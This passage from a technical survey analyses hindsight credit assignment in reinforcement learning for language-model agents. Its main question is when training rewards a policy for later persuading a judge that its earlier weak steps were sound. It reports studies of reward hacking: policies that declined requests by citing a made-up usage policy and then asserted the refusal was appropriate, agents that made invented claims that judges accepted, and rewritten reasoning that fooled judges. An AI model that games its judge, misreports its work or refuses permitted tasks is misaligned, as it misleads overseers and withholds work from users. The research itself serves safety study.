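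Clipping caps each weight at 1.2, but the limit is often lower in practice. Since H cannot exceed 1, a weight can reach 1.2 only if the attempt's mean H is 0.83 or less, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.4. If the policy already assigns high probability to its actions, an echo can raise their scores only slightly.

But the trainer then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can enlarge a small difference. Tan and colleagues describe this normalization both as specific to a time step and as covering all states. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed in ten steps, and all weights are equal except that of one echoed action. If the trainer compares credited returns at the same time step, the echoed action has a higher return than the other seven, which are equal. Its standardized value is then about 2.5, whether the echo raised its weight by 2% or 20%.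 If the trainer pools all steps, the discount also adds variation, and an echo that raises the weight to 1.12 adds only about 0.8 to the standardized value of an action near the middle.

When one action is echoed, dividing by the attempt's mean H lowers the weights of the other nine, which should penalize them. In a successful attempt, though, the do-no-harm rule sets any resulting negative values to zero, so the echoed action can keep its gain while the penalty on the others disappears. In a failed attempt, R is 0, so an echo cannot add any reward through these weights.

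The environment can also produce an echo, even when the policy adds no commentary. When an agent cools a potato in ALFWorld, the environment responds, "You cool the potato 2 using the fridge 1." If the final observation restates the last action like this, including it in the prompt could make that action more likely. This might contribute to the low scores for preparatory actions, although the final action may also be easier to recognize as useful.

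### Comparing probabilities with and without the ending

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, restored the missing comparison. Their method computes the probability of each action twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that includes the final observation:

raw ratio = probability with the final observation / probability with the original prompt

Both probabilities are geometric means over the action's tokens. An action whose probability is 0.9 both with and without the ending has a ratio of 1, and one that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when the ending is included has a ratio of 2. The trainer divides each ratio by the attempt's mean ratio and, like HCAPO, clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies this weight by the discounted reward and averages the result with that of the next step.

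RELACE then compares each action with others taken from nearly identical observations in the same task. This idea comes from GiGPO, a training method that compares the outcomes of different actions taken in the same state. If there is nothing to compare an action with, it gets no step-level adjustment. As in HCAPO, the trainer removes negative adjustments from successful attempts, adds the rest to the GRPO advantage and applies the sum to every token in the action.

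With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, RELACE reached 96.4% success on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop, compared with 77.9% and 71.4% for GRPO. On WebShop, GiGPO alone reached 73.8%, and weighting its returns by the hindsight probability raised this to 75.8%. The full RELACE method, which also uses the original probability, reached 79.4%.

This ordering supports correcting for actions that were likely anyway, but the evidence is limited. Results varied by more than two percentage points between training runs for both GiGPO and RELACE. The two methods also used different discounts per step, 0.6 for RELACE and 0.95 for the GiGPO baseline. A steeper discount changes how strongly training favors actions near the end.

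Later commentary has almost no way to affect the score, because the printed prompts contain nothing the policy wrote after the step. They keep the observations and actions from before the step and replace the original task with an instruction to reach the exact final observation, which the policy can affect only by acting on the environment.

If a similar method included later remarks, however, comparing the two probabilities would not remove the effect of an echo. Dividing by the original probability corrects for how likely the action already was, but an echo changes only the hindsight probability. In the ten-action example, the echoed action would have a raw ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, while the others would stay at 1. Dividing by the mean would give it a weight of 1.74, which clipping would reduce to 1.2. HCAPO's weight in the same example was only 1.12, mainly because of the power of 1/5.

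Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measures of retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution. They say that HCA's formal properties do not make their estimate unbiased.

### Counting successes instead of reading text

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid estimating the probability of an action's text. They use the version of the HCA ratio that conditions on success:

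h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | next state) / P(success | current state)

This assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. In the earlier question-answering example, looking up the answer takes the agent from a state with a 60% chance of success to one with a 90% chance, so the ratio is again 1.5.

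The method estimates these chances from eight attempts at the same task. It merges identical environment states into a graph and counts how often the policy took each action from each state. The goal has a value of 1 and a failed ending has a value of 0. The value of every other state is:

value of a state = 0.95 × average value of the states that followed it

A state's value is discounted by a factor of 0.95 for each step left to the goal, so longer routes are worth less. If every attempt that reached a state went on to the goal in two steps, that state has a value of 0.95² = 0.90. An action's credit is the logarithm of the next state's value minus the logarithm of the current state's value, with values below 0.01 treated as 0.01. The trainer standardizes these credits among actions taken from the same state, adds them to the GRPO advantage and uses the sum to update the policy at that step.

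Because the attempts share one graph, an action in a failed attempt can still get credit from the value of the state it led to, if other attempts often succeeded from that state. HCAPO and RELACE multiply their weights by the attempt's own reward, so they cannot identify promising actions in an attempt with a reward of 0.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, GraphHCA reached 95.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 71.1% for GRPO. Using the best observed continuation from each state instead of the average lowered this to 90.1%, which suggests that recording how reliably a state leads to success helps. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model that reads images to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and its success rate rose from 71.1% to 84.0%. The graph calculations took less than 0.1% of the training time.

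GraphHCA does not use a model to read or score text, so praise or an echo can affect the credit only by changing the state of the environment. This reliance on environment states makes the method less useful for written solutions, which rarely share a state after their first few words. GraphHCA gives no step-level credit to an action from a state that occurs only once, so little more than ordinary GRPO would remain.

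### How large are the gains?

The three papers report large improvements, but their baselines differ. These are the success rates for the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Source | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: new method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues (HCAPO) | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi (RELACE) | 83.3% | 97.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
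| Zhu and colleagues (GraphHCA) | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |

HCAPO scores lower on WebShop than GRPO does in the other two papers, so its 7.7-point gain depends on which GRPO baseline is the right comparison. On ALFWorld, HCAPO beats all three GRPO results.

The ranking of the new methods is also uncertain. The papers on RELACE and GraphHCA both compare their ALFWorld results with HCAPO's 91.4%, but HCAPO reached 96.9% with smoothing, which is close to RELACE's result and equal to GraphHCA's. The methods also differ in several parts of training, so these comparisons cannot show how much of a gain comes from seeing the future.

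### Changing only what the judge sees

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* by Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison using *decision models*, which output a choice or a score instead of written text. The study independently varied whether the judge was shown the prefix or the whole trajectory and which question it was given about an action.

- The *progress* question asked whether the action made a useful contribution to the goal.
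- The *value* question asked how likely the task was to succeed if the agent took the action and then continued with the same policy.

They first tested six models as judges on recorded attempts. In one test, the agent was already at an object's destination but still had to clean, heat or cool the object. Placing it immediately was an easy mistake that would leave the task unfinished. The judges scored the agent's next action in attempts that went on to succeed. With the progress question, JEV, the model later used for training, gave an average score of 0.41 when shown the prefix and 0.59 when shown the whole trajectory. The other five models also gave higher average scores with the whole trajectory.

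The task with the heated mug shows how JEV's scores changed as more of the future became visible. The percentages refer to the part of the trajectory that remained after the action and the environment's immediate response:

| Action | Prefix | Response | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
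| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The mistake at first looked better because the immediate response confirmed that the mug was in the cabinet. Opening the microwave gained credit once the judge could see that the agent had used it to heat the mug. The final scores are still imperfect. Putting the cold mug away, an unnecessary detour, scored 0.60, while the necessary step of going to the microwave scored 0.50.

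Across all the trajectories in this test, the ranking of actions generally moved further from the prefix ranking as JEV was given more of each trajectory, but these changes were not necessarily improvements.

For evidence of accuracy, they labeled actions in 462 ALFWorld trajectories using the environment's records. *Milestone* actions achieved a subgoal, while *no-op* actions changed nothing and revealed nothing new. With the whole trajectory in view, JEV's average scores were:

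| Question | Milestone | Other actions | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the action help? | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Will the task succeed? | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The value question barely separated useful actions from useless ones, because a judge that can see how an attempt ended gives nearly the same answer for every action in it. The progress question separated them clearly, and all six models showed a larger gap with it than with the value question.

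Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. For each action, the trainer subtracted the average score of all actions in the group of attempts and added half of the difference to the GRPO advantage. The result applied to every token the policy had written for that action. Success rates were as follows:

| What the judge saw and answered | ALFWorld | WebShop |
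|---|---|---|
| No judge (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Prefix, will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix, did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole trajectory, will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole trajectory, did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When the judge evaluated what each action had contributed (the progress question), hindsight raised success by 4.6 points on ALFWorld and 4.8 on WebShop. With the value question, hindsight lowered success by 9.7 points on ALFWorld and made almost no difference on WebShop.

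The advantage was largest on ALFWorld tasks in which the agent had to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it. The policy trained with hindsight and the progress question completed 86.8% of these, 6.9 to 16.2 percentage points more than the policies trained with the other three kinds of score. It also needed fewer actions. On WebShop, it completed 71.1% of tasks within ten actions, while the others completed 60.9% to 62.2%.

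JEV was useful as a judge even though it completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself. It is easier to recognize that opening the microwave helped, after seeing the mug come out hot, than to choose to open it beforehand.

The size of the benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues evaluated each trained policy three times, which doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they trained the policies again. They also took the GRPO results from the GiGPO paper instead of running that baseline themselves. The comparison between prefix and hindsight scores is stronger because the four policies compared came from the same training setup.

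These environments give the policy little opportunity to justify its earlier actions. JEV did not see the policy's reasoning, and an ALFWorld action is only a short command, so the policy had no ordinary way to tell the judge that an earlier action had been wise. A comment entered as a command would be invalid, and the training setup penalizes invalid actions by 0.1. WebShop lets the agent write its own search queries, but adding praise for an earlier click would probably make the search results worse. The attempts were also short, with at most 30 actions on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop.

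The clearest evidence that hindsight improves training therefore comes from a setup in which the policy had little opportunity to communicate with the judge. CriticSearch gives the policy much more opportunity because its critic reads the policy's reasoning after every search. However, its experiments do not compare hindsight scores with prefix scores or test whether the reasoning changes the critic's labels.

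## When does training pay for a later justification?

A critic that reads the policy's reasoning gives the policy a chance to defend its earlier steps. Training will teach the policy to do this only if the defending tokens earn more reward than what it could have written instead. This requires the critic to raise the earlier step's score when it reads the defense, and the credit rule to pass some of that increase on to the defending tokens.

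### Why a later step normally earns nothing from an earlier score

Methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO adjust the policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. Let d_j be the change in the policy's parameters that most increases the log-probability of step j, given everything before it. The simplest estimate of the update multiplies each step's direction by the reward of the whole trajectory:

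update = average over trajectories of the sum over steps j of [ d_j × total reward ]

The total includes the rewards of steps 1 to j − 1, which the policy could no longer affect when it wrote step j. Trainers therefore often replace the total with the *reward-to-go*, the reward of step j plus the rewards of all later steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is often the first practical improvement over the simplest REINFORCE estimator, because it reduces the variance of the update without changing its average.

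The usual explanation is that an action cannot influence past rewards. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this. Once the first j − 1 steps exist, an earlier reward is a fixed number, whatever the policy writes at step j. The average of d_j over everything the policy might write is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so making one option more likely makes others less likely. Multiplying d_j by a fixed reward leaves that average at zero, so the earlier reward has no effect on average.

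The puzzle about the last digit of 7 to the power of 100 gives a small example. Suppose that at step 3 the policy either defends its guess or stays silent, with equal probability, and that a single parameter controls this choice. The direction d_3 is then +0.5 for the defense and −0.5 for silence. If the prefix score of step 1 is 0.3, its average push toward the defense is:

0.5 × (+0.5) × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.3 = 0

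### What changes when the judge reads the ending

This argument requires the reward for step 1 to be the same whatever step 3 contains. Siboni states the premise explicitly: the reward at a given time depends only on the trajectory up to that time. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (2020) lists it as an assumption, that a reward "only depends on the past but not on the future". Prefix scores satisfy it and hindsight scores do not. If the judge gives step 1 a score of 0.7 after a defense and 0.3 after silence, the average push becomes:

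0.5 × (+0.5) × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.3 = +0.10

The score of step 1 now makes the defense in step 3 more likely.

OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its introductory course on reinforcement learning, uses an everyday example to explain why the cancellation fails. Every morning a person either jogs or goes to work early, with a 50-50 chance of each. Knowing what happened before the choice doesn't change those odds, but knowing that the person later went to work early reveals that there was no jog. Similarly, a hindsight score of step 1 carries information about step 3, because the judge computes the score after step 3 and partly from it.

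Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) give a general rule for such cases in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. A *stochastic computation graph* is a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Some quantities are random samples, such as the steps a policy writes, and others are costs (rewards with the sign reversed). They prove that the exact update multiplies each sample's direction by the sum of all the costs that sample influences, directly or through other quantities.

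For a trajectory with three steps, the arrows look like this:

| Step | Prefix scores it influences | Hindsight scores it influences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The middle column is reward-to-go. In the right-hand column, every step influences every score, so the exact update for step 3 includes the scores of steps 1 and 2. If a developer maximizes the sum of the hindsight scores, the exact update therefore rewards later tokens for raising earlier scores. The estimate is correct, because defending step 1 does increase the sum. A trainer can leave out the earlier scores, but the update then no longer follows the gradient of the sum.

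The theorem also has a term for costs that depend directly on the policy's parameters. This term is zero if the judge stays fixed during training, as the critic in CriticSearch does. HCAPO computes its hindsight scores from the policy's own probabilities, so updating the policy also changes how it scores a given text. An update that treats the scores as fixed numbers leaves out this effect.

### The three endings under different credit rules

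To illustrate the effect of a credit rule, imagine a judge that tries to score each step by whether it was sound. The judge gives the unsupported guess 0.3 if the policy says nothing more about it. A confident defense raises the score to 0.7, while an admission lowers it to 0.1 because it confirms that the policy was guessing. The judge also takes 0.1 off step 3 for an empty defense and adds 0.1 for a proof.

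| Ending | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Defends the guess | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Admits and repairs it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Suppose the trainer rewards every token with the sum, and the three endings are equally common. The mean reward is about 1.97, so the advantages are +0.23 for the defense, −0.07 for silence and −0.17 for the repair. Training makes the defense more likely and discourages the repair most, even though the repair is the only ending with a complete argument. The outcome reward doesn't correct this, because all three answers are right.

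Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, turns these advantages into +1.37, −0.39 and −0.98. The division can enlarge a small difference, as with the echo in HCAPO, so a slightly persuadable judge can have as much effect as an easily persuaded one.

Other credit rules give the tokens of step 3 different rewards for the same endings:

| Credit rule | Silent | Defends | Repairs | Favors |
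|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all step scores | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Defense |
| Lowest step score, for every token | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Defense |
| The step's own score | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Repair |
| Reward-to-go | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Repair |
| Fixed total of 1, for every token | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| The step's own share of a fixed total of 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.50 | Repair |

Rewarding every token with the lowest score strengthens the incentive to defend the guess. The difference in reward between defending the guess and repairing it grows from 0.4 to 0.6, because the guess is the lowest-scoring step and the other scores no longer dilute it.

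When each step is rewarded only with its own score, step 3 gains nothing if the judge rates step 1 higher. The defense then scores 0.1 less than silence, and the repair scores 0.1 more. Under this rule, the trainer no longer maximizes the sum of the scores or any other single total.

Reward-to-go gives the same numbers here because step 3 is the last step. In a longer attempt, it would also credit step 3 with the scores of the steps that followed. The result depends on the trainer recording step 1's score as a reward at step 1. If the trainer delivers all the scores at the end, when the judge computes them, every score arrives after step 3, so reward-to-go equals the sum and favors the defense.

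When the total reward is fixed, the scores only determine how it is divided among the steps. A defense cannot increase the reward if every token receives the whole total. But if each step receives only its own share, a defense raises step 1's share from 0.16 to 0.32, and part of that increase comes out of step 3's share.

The same judge and the same scores can thus push the policy in opposite directions. In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang recommends that researchers state how a credit estimate enters training, such as through the reward, the advantage or a weight on the loss. For hindsight scores, this detail determines whether training reinforces defending an earlier output.

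### What if the judge is harder to persuade?

The example also depends on the judge. These are the sums for four imagined judges that differ only in how they score step 1 after each ending:

| How the judge treats later text about step 1 | Silent | Defends | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the defense and marks down the admission | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Ignores both | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Ignores the defense and marks down the admission | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
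| Accepts the defense and credits the proof (0.8 for step 1) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

A judge that ignores later remarks favors the repair even when every token receives the sum. The third judge is more troubling because it makes no obvious mistake. The defense doesn't raise its score for the guess, and it lowers that score only when the policy truthfully reports that it was guessing. The sum is still higher when the policy stays silent, because the admission lowers the score for step 1 by 0.2 points and the proof adds back only 0.1. Training with a judge that isn't swayed by defenses can therefore still teach the policy not to admit its mistakes.

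The fourth judge scores the guess by whether it turned out to be useful, and gives it 0.8 once the policy has proved it. The repair then earns the most reward, so a policy that can prove its guess would learn to do so. But the defense still earns more than silence, so a policy that cannot prove its guess would have an incentive to defend it.

### How much persuasion does it take?

A simple condition covers most of these cases. Let b be the average amount by which a defense raises the earlier step's score, and c the amount by which it lowers the score of the step that contains it. Let w be the weight of the earlier score in the credit of the defending tokens, with the step's own score having a weight of 1. The defense beats silence if:

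w × b > c

In the first judge's scores, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. Under the sum, w = 1, so the defense gains 0.3. If each step is rewarded only with its own score, w = 0 and the defense loses 0.1. The two endings earn the same reward at w = 0.25, so with these scores a rule favors the defense whenever more than a quarter of the earlier score reaches later tokens.

The value of b must be an average, because some defenses will backfire. If a defense raises the earlier score by 0.4 in 40% of cases and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest, b is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. When the step rewards are summed, this defense produces no net gain on average.

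A defense can also take up space that the policy needed for the task. Suppose the trainer adds half of the summed step scores to an outcome reward of 0 or 1. If the defense raises the judge's summed scores by 0.3, it adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the total reward. It therefore still raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of success by less than 15 percentage points. An extra sentence at the end of a solution, when the policy already has its answer, is unlikely to lower that chance by so much.

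If the policy writes the defense as a separate fourth step, the sum also rewards it for adding a step. Suppose the defense raises step 1 from 0.3 to 0.7, leaves steps 2 and 3 at 0.8, and itself scores only 0.2. The sum rises from 1.9 to 2.5, with 0.4 of the increase coming from persuading the judge and 0.2 from having one more step with a positive score. The average per step falls slightly, from 0.633 to 0.625, so dividing by the number of steps would remove the gain in this case.

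### What the published rules would pay for

Liu and colleagues, in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, rewarded each action almost entirely on its own score. An action can affect the credit of others only through the group average that the trainer subtracts. If a group contains 80 scores and an action's defense of an earlier one raises the earlier action's score by 0.4, the average rises by 0.005. Since step scores have a weight of 0.5, the higher average lowers the credit of every action in the group by 0.0025. The defending action receives none of the 0.4 increase. The judge also could not read the policy's reasoning.

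Averages taken within a single attempt have a larger effect. Schulman and colleagues proved that a trainer can subtract a baseline from a sample's reward without biasing the update if the baseline uses only quantities that the sample doesn't influence. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) likewise builds baselines from quantities that do not descend from the sample in the graph. The scores of earlier steps meet this condition if they are prefix scores, but not if they are hindsight scores, because later text can change hindsight scores.

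If a trainer subtracted each attempt's own average in the example, step 3 would receive 0.17 for silence, −0.03 for the defense and 0.30 for the repair. A higher earlier score now lowers the later step's reward, which corresponds to a negative w. Such a rule discourages defenses, but it also rewards later steps for lowering the scores of earlier ones.

CriticSearch has this property, because Zhang and colleagues divide each search's label by the number of Good labels in the attempt. Suppose the critic labels the first of three searches Bad and the other two Good. The shares are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If the reasoning in the third turn persuades the critic that the first search was also Good, every search gets 1/3. The step scores have a weight of 0.25 in the final advantage, so the changes are:

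| Search | Share before | Share after | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, which the policy defends | 0 | 1/3 | +0.083 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −0.042 |
| 3, whose turn contains the defense | 1/2 | 1/3 | −0.042 |

The defending turn loses part of its reward because its share falls from 1/k to 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of searches already labeled Good. The loss is smaller when k is larger. If the critic labels the third search Bad, its share is 0 with or without the defense, so the turn loses nothing. A defense just before the final answer might also avoid the loss, because the critic labels only searches and that turn contains none.

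Training would reward the opposite strategy, criticizing an earlier search. If all three searches are labeled Good, each receives a 1/3 share. If reasoning in the third turn convinces the critic that the first search was useless, the third search's share rises to 1/2 and its advantage rises by 0.042. The increase is the same whether the reasoning accurately admits that the first search failed or unfairly criticizes a search that helped.

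In HCAPO, Tan and colleagues divide each action's hindsight score by the attempt's mean, so raising one step's score also lowers the other steps' weights. In the earlier example of an echo among ten actions, the step that wrote the echo would be one of the nine whose weights fell. It would gain nothing directly from the echo and would lose about 1% of its weight.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule, PURE, which judges a solution by its worst step. They developed it to stop policies from exploiting steps that reliably score well. Steps up to and including the worst one receive the lowest score, and later steps receive 0 because they "do not contribute to the objective".

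This reasoning is correct for the prefix scores that PURE uses. With hindsight scores it would fail, because a later step could change which step is the worst and how bad it looks. To estimate the effect, the illustrative scores can be put through PURE's formula. Cheng and colleagues approximate the worst-step rule by giving low scores much more weight:

adjusted score = score × exp(−score / 0.1) / sum over all steps of exp(−score / 0.1)

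Each step then receives its own adjusted score plus those of all later steps. The process reward model gives incorrect steps negative scores, so subtracting 0.5 from each score in the example roughly converts it to the same scale. Step 3 would then receive 0.002 when followed by silence, 0.084 when followed by the defense, and almost nothing when followed by the repair.

The defense earns much more reward than the silent ending, although step 3 receives none of the reward that the trainer assigns to step 1. After the silent ending, step 1 scores so far below the other steps that it gets nearly all the weight. After the defense, steps 1 and 3 tie for the lowest score, so step 3's own positive score starts to count. If all the scores were negative, the same shift in weight would penalize the defense. A rule that appears to credit only present and future steps can therefore still let earlier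 scores affect the reward for later tokens, and the direction of the effect can depend on where zero falls on the scale.

### An indirect effect that remains

Rewarding each step with its own score removes the direct reward for defending an earlier weak step. The defense still affects training, because the weak step's tokens receive that step's hindsight score, including any increase from the defense.

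Suppose, again for illustration, that weak steps score 0.3 and strong steps score 0.7. The policy follows 80% of its weak steps with a defense that raises their score by 0.3. The average score of a weak step is then:

0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54

The gap between strong and weak steps shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16. If the policy chooses each kind half the time, the average push toward strong steps falls in proportion, from 0.10 to 0.04. Training still discourages weak steps, but only 40% as strongly as before.

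The gap closes when the fraction of weak steps the policy defends, multiplied by the amount each defense adds, reaches 0.4. This happens, for example, if the policy defends 80% of weak steps and each defense adds 0.5. Beyond that point, training favors weak steps. Defending strong steps offsets this effect, and would restore the gap to 0.40 if the policy defended them as often and gained as much each time. However, strong steps have less room for improvement on a scale that ends at 1.

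Admissions have the opposite effect from defenses. If the policy follows half of its weak steps with admissions, and each admission lowers the step's score by 0.2, the average score for all weak steps falls to 0.2 and the gap widens to 0.5. A policy that reports its weak steps therefore receives a stronger signal to avoid them.

The puzzle shows the same thing under the rule used by Liu and colleagues. Imagine a group in which every attempt contains the same unsupported guess and ends in the same way. The step-score part of the guess's advantage would be:

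| How every attempt ends | Score of the guess | Average of all scores | Part of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.3 | 0.633 | −0.167 |
| Defends | 0.7 | 0.733 | −0.017 |
| Repairs | 0.1 | 0.600 | −0.250 |

If the policy always defends its guess, the penalty falls by about 90%. If it always admits and corrects the guess, the penalty is 50% larger than if it says nothing about it.

A policy can defend its earlier outputs even if reward training never taught it to, because it may have learned the habit from human writing in its original training data. Rewarding each step with its own score would slowly weaken the habit if defenses lower the score of the step that contains them, but not if they leave that score unchanged.

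Because step 1 influences what the policy writes later, training on its hindsight score also favors versions of step 1 that tend to lead to a successful defense. For example, ending a guess with "the reason for this choice will become clear" might make a later justification more likely, and the tokens in that phrase would also receive the higher score.

The outcome reward limits the damage when weak steps lead to wrong answers. If one attempt in four succeeds, its outcome advantage is about 2.3 higher than a failure's. With a weight of 0.5, a defense that adds 0.4 to a step score changes the advantage by only about 0.2. The defense matters more when all attempts in a group have the same outcome, because only the step scores then distinguish them. This includes groups of correct solutions that rest on lucky guesses, and groups in which every attempt failed, where the summed hindsight scores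 could give the best-defended failure a positive advantage.

### What the incentive needs

Training directly teaches a policy to justify its earlier steps only if four conditions hold together:

- The judge is persuadable.
- The judge can see the policy's commentary.
- The credit rule pays the commentary for its effect on earlier scores.
- The policy tries such commentary often enough for training to reinforce it.

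Training favors a later defense of an earlier step when such defenses raise the judge's score for that step, on average, by more than the reward the policy loses by writing them. This can happen even if some defenses fail. The average depends on the defenses the policy currently writes, so it can change during training. A judge that doesn't raise the score for an untrained policy's clumsy defenses may do so for better ones later.

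Hiding the commentary from the judge prevents both the direct incentive and the indirect effect, because a defense the judge never sees cannot change any step's score.

The credit rule affects only the direct incentive to defend an earlier step. Training on the sum of the scores rewards a later defense, as does training on the lowest score if every token receives it. Giving each step only its own score does not reward a later defense, and CriticSearch's shares usually penalize it. These distinctions don't apply when the defense is in the same step as the weak claim. The judge reads both together, so the defense can raise that step's own score, including under prefix scoring.

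The policy also has to write a defense before training can reinforce it. If the policy defends its guess in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including a defense. At 10%, the chance is 57%. The average push toward the defense also depends on how common it is. With a gain of 0.3 over silence, the push is 0.075 when the policy defends itself half the time and 0.003 when it does so 1% of the time. A rare defense therefore spreads slowly at first and faster as it becomes more common.

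The indirect effect can occur even if training never rewards the defense itself. It requires only a persuadable judge that can see the commentary and a policy that already defends its weak steps more successfully than its strong ones.

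## Have policies been seen to exploit step scores?

Existing experiments bear on two of these conditions. Several show that judges give higher scores for text that doesn't improve an attempt, and several show that policies learn during training to get reward they haven't earned. Most of these experiments, however, used one reward for the whole response or involved exploits that changed the scored step itself. Raising an earlier step's score by defending that step later is a narrower case.

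### Do judges check what an agent says about its work?

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk to measure which mistakes a judge detects. A scripted agent handles refund requests by following a written procedure, with steps such as looking up the order, reading the refund policy, and confirming that the item is eligible. A program inserts a single fault into a copy of a correct run, so every faulty run has a matching correct run. The test set contains 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 for each of six types of fault.

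Four types of fault, such as refunding money without checking eligibility, leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the request and reply were identical, so these rates are not evidence of detection. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

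The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. In a follow-up, the judge saw every step but was asked only whether the reply was good, and it flagged 138 of the 200. It caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

The step-checking judge was much worse at checking the agent's own claims. In another type of fault, the agent follows the procedure but adds an invented claim or promise to its reply, such as saying it has canceled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. In its written explanations for the 41 missed cases, the judge discussed the reply in 39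 and, in 11, mentioned the invented sentence but accepted it.

The judge could have checked the invented promise against the record, but it usually failed to. Inventing a promise is not retroactive justification, because it does not defend an earlier step. However, a judge has even less to check when a policy remarks that an earlier step was wise.

Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk itself for 60 requests. A rule checker found 13 runs in which the agent stopped too early, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if the request had been resolved. These replies may have misled the judge, but Mohammadi did not test this. The same model was also both agent and judge.

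*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It rewrote only an agent's stated reasoning, keeping the actions and observations fixed, and found that judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90% across 800 trajectories of web tasks.

Information about the outcome can sway a judge too. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a model to label the steps of mathematical solutions and trained process reward models on the labels. On a test of finding the first error in a solution, labels from a single check gave a score of 63.9 out of 100. Showing the labeling model the correct answer raised this to 66.4, but a majority vote over 16 checks without the answer reached 67.5. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer anchored the labeling model, which accepted flawed steps when the solution ended correctly and rejected sound ones when it didn't.

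### Does training find text that sways the judge?

The published result closest to a learned retroactive justification comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained policies to follow many kinds of instructions for which no program can check the response. A judge gave each finished response a single score from 0 to 9. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled the judges' training data and later graded the policies.

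Policies trained against judges that scored immediately earned rising scores from their own judge but eventually falling scores from the larger model. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring did well with both, but they had learned to decline the request, cite a made-up usage policy, and add an assessment that declining was appropriate. One 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash when judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. Early trials had produced text written to win high scores, so Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against it to the scoring instructions.

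The closing assessment works like a retroactive justification of the refusal. Every token received the reward for the whole response, so training could reward the policy for writing the assessment. But a single score does not show how much the assessment contributed, or whether a separate score for the refusal would have risen.

Policies can also learn to describe work they have not done. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained policies with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. The weighted total became one reward for the response. They compared two ways of preparing a policy for this training:

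- In the first, the policy imitated finished responses that a larger model had written with the rubric in view.
- In the second, the policy wrote its own responses, and the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next token.

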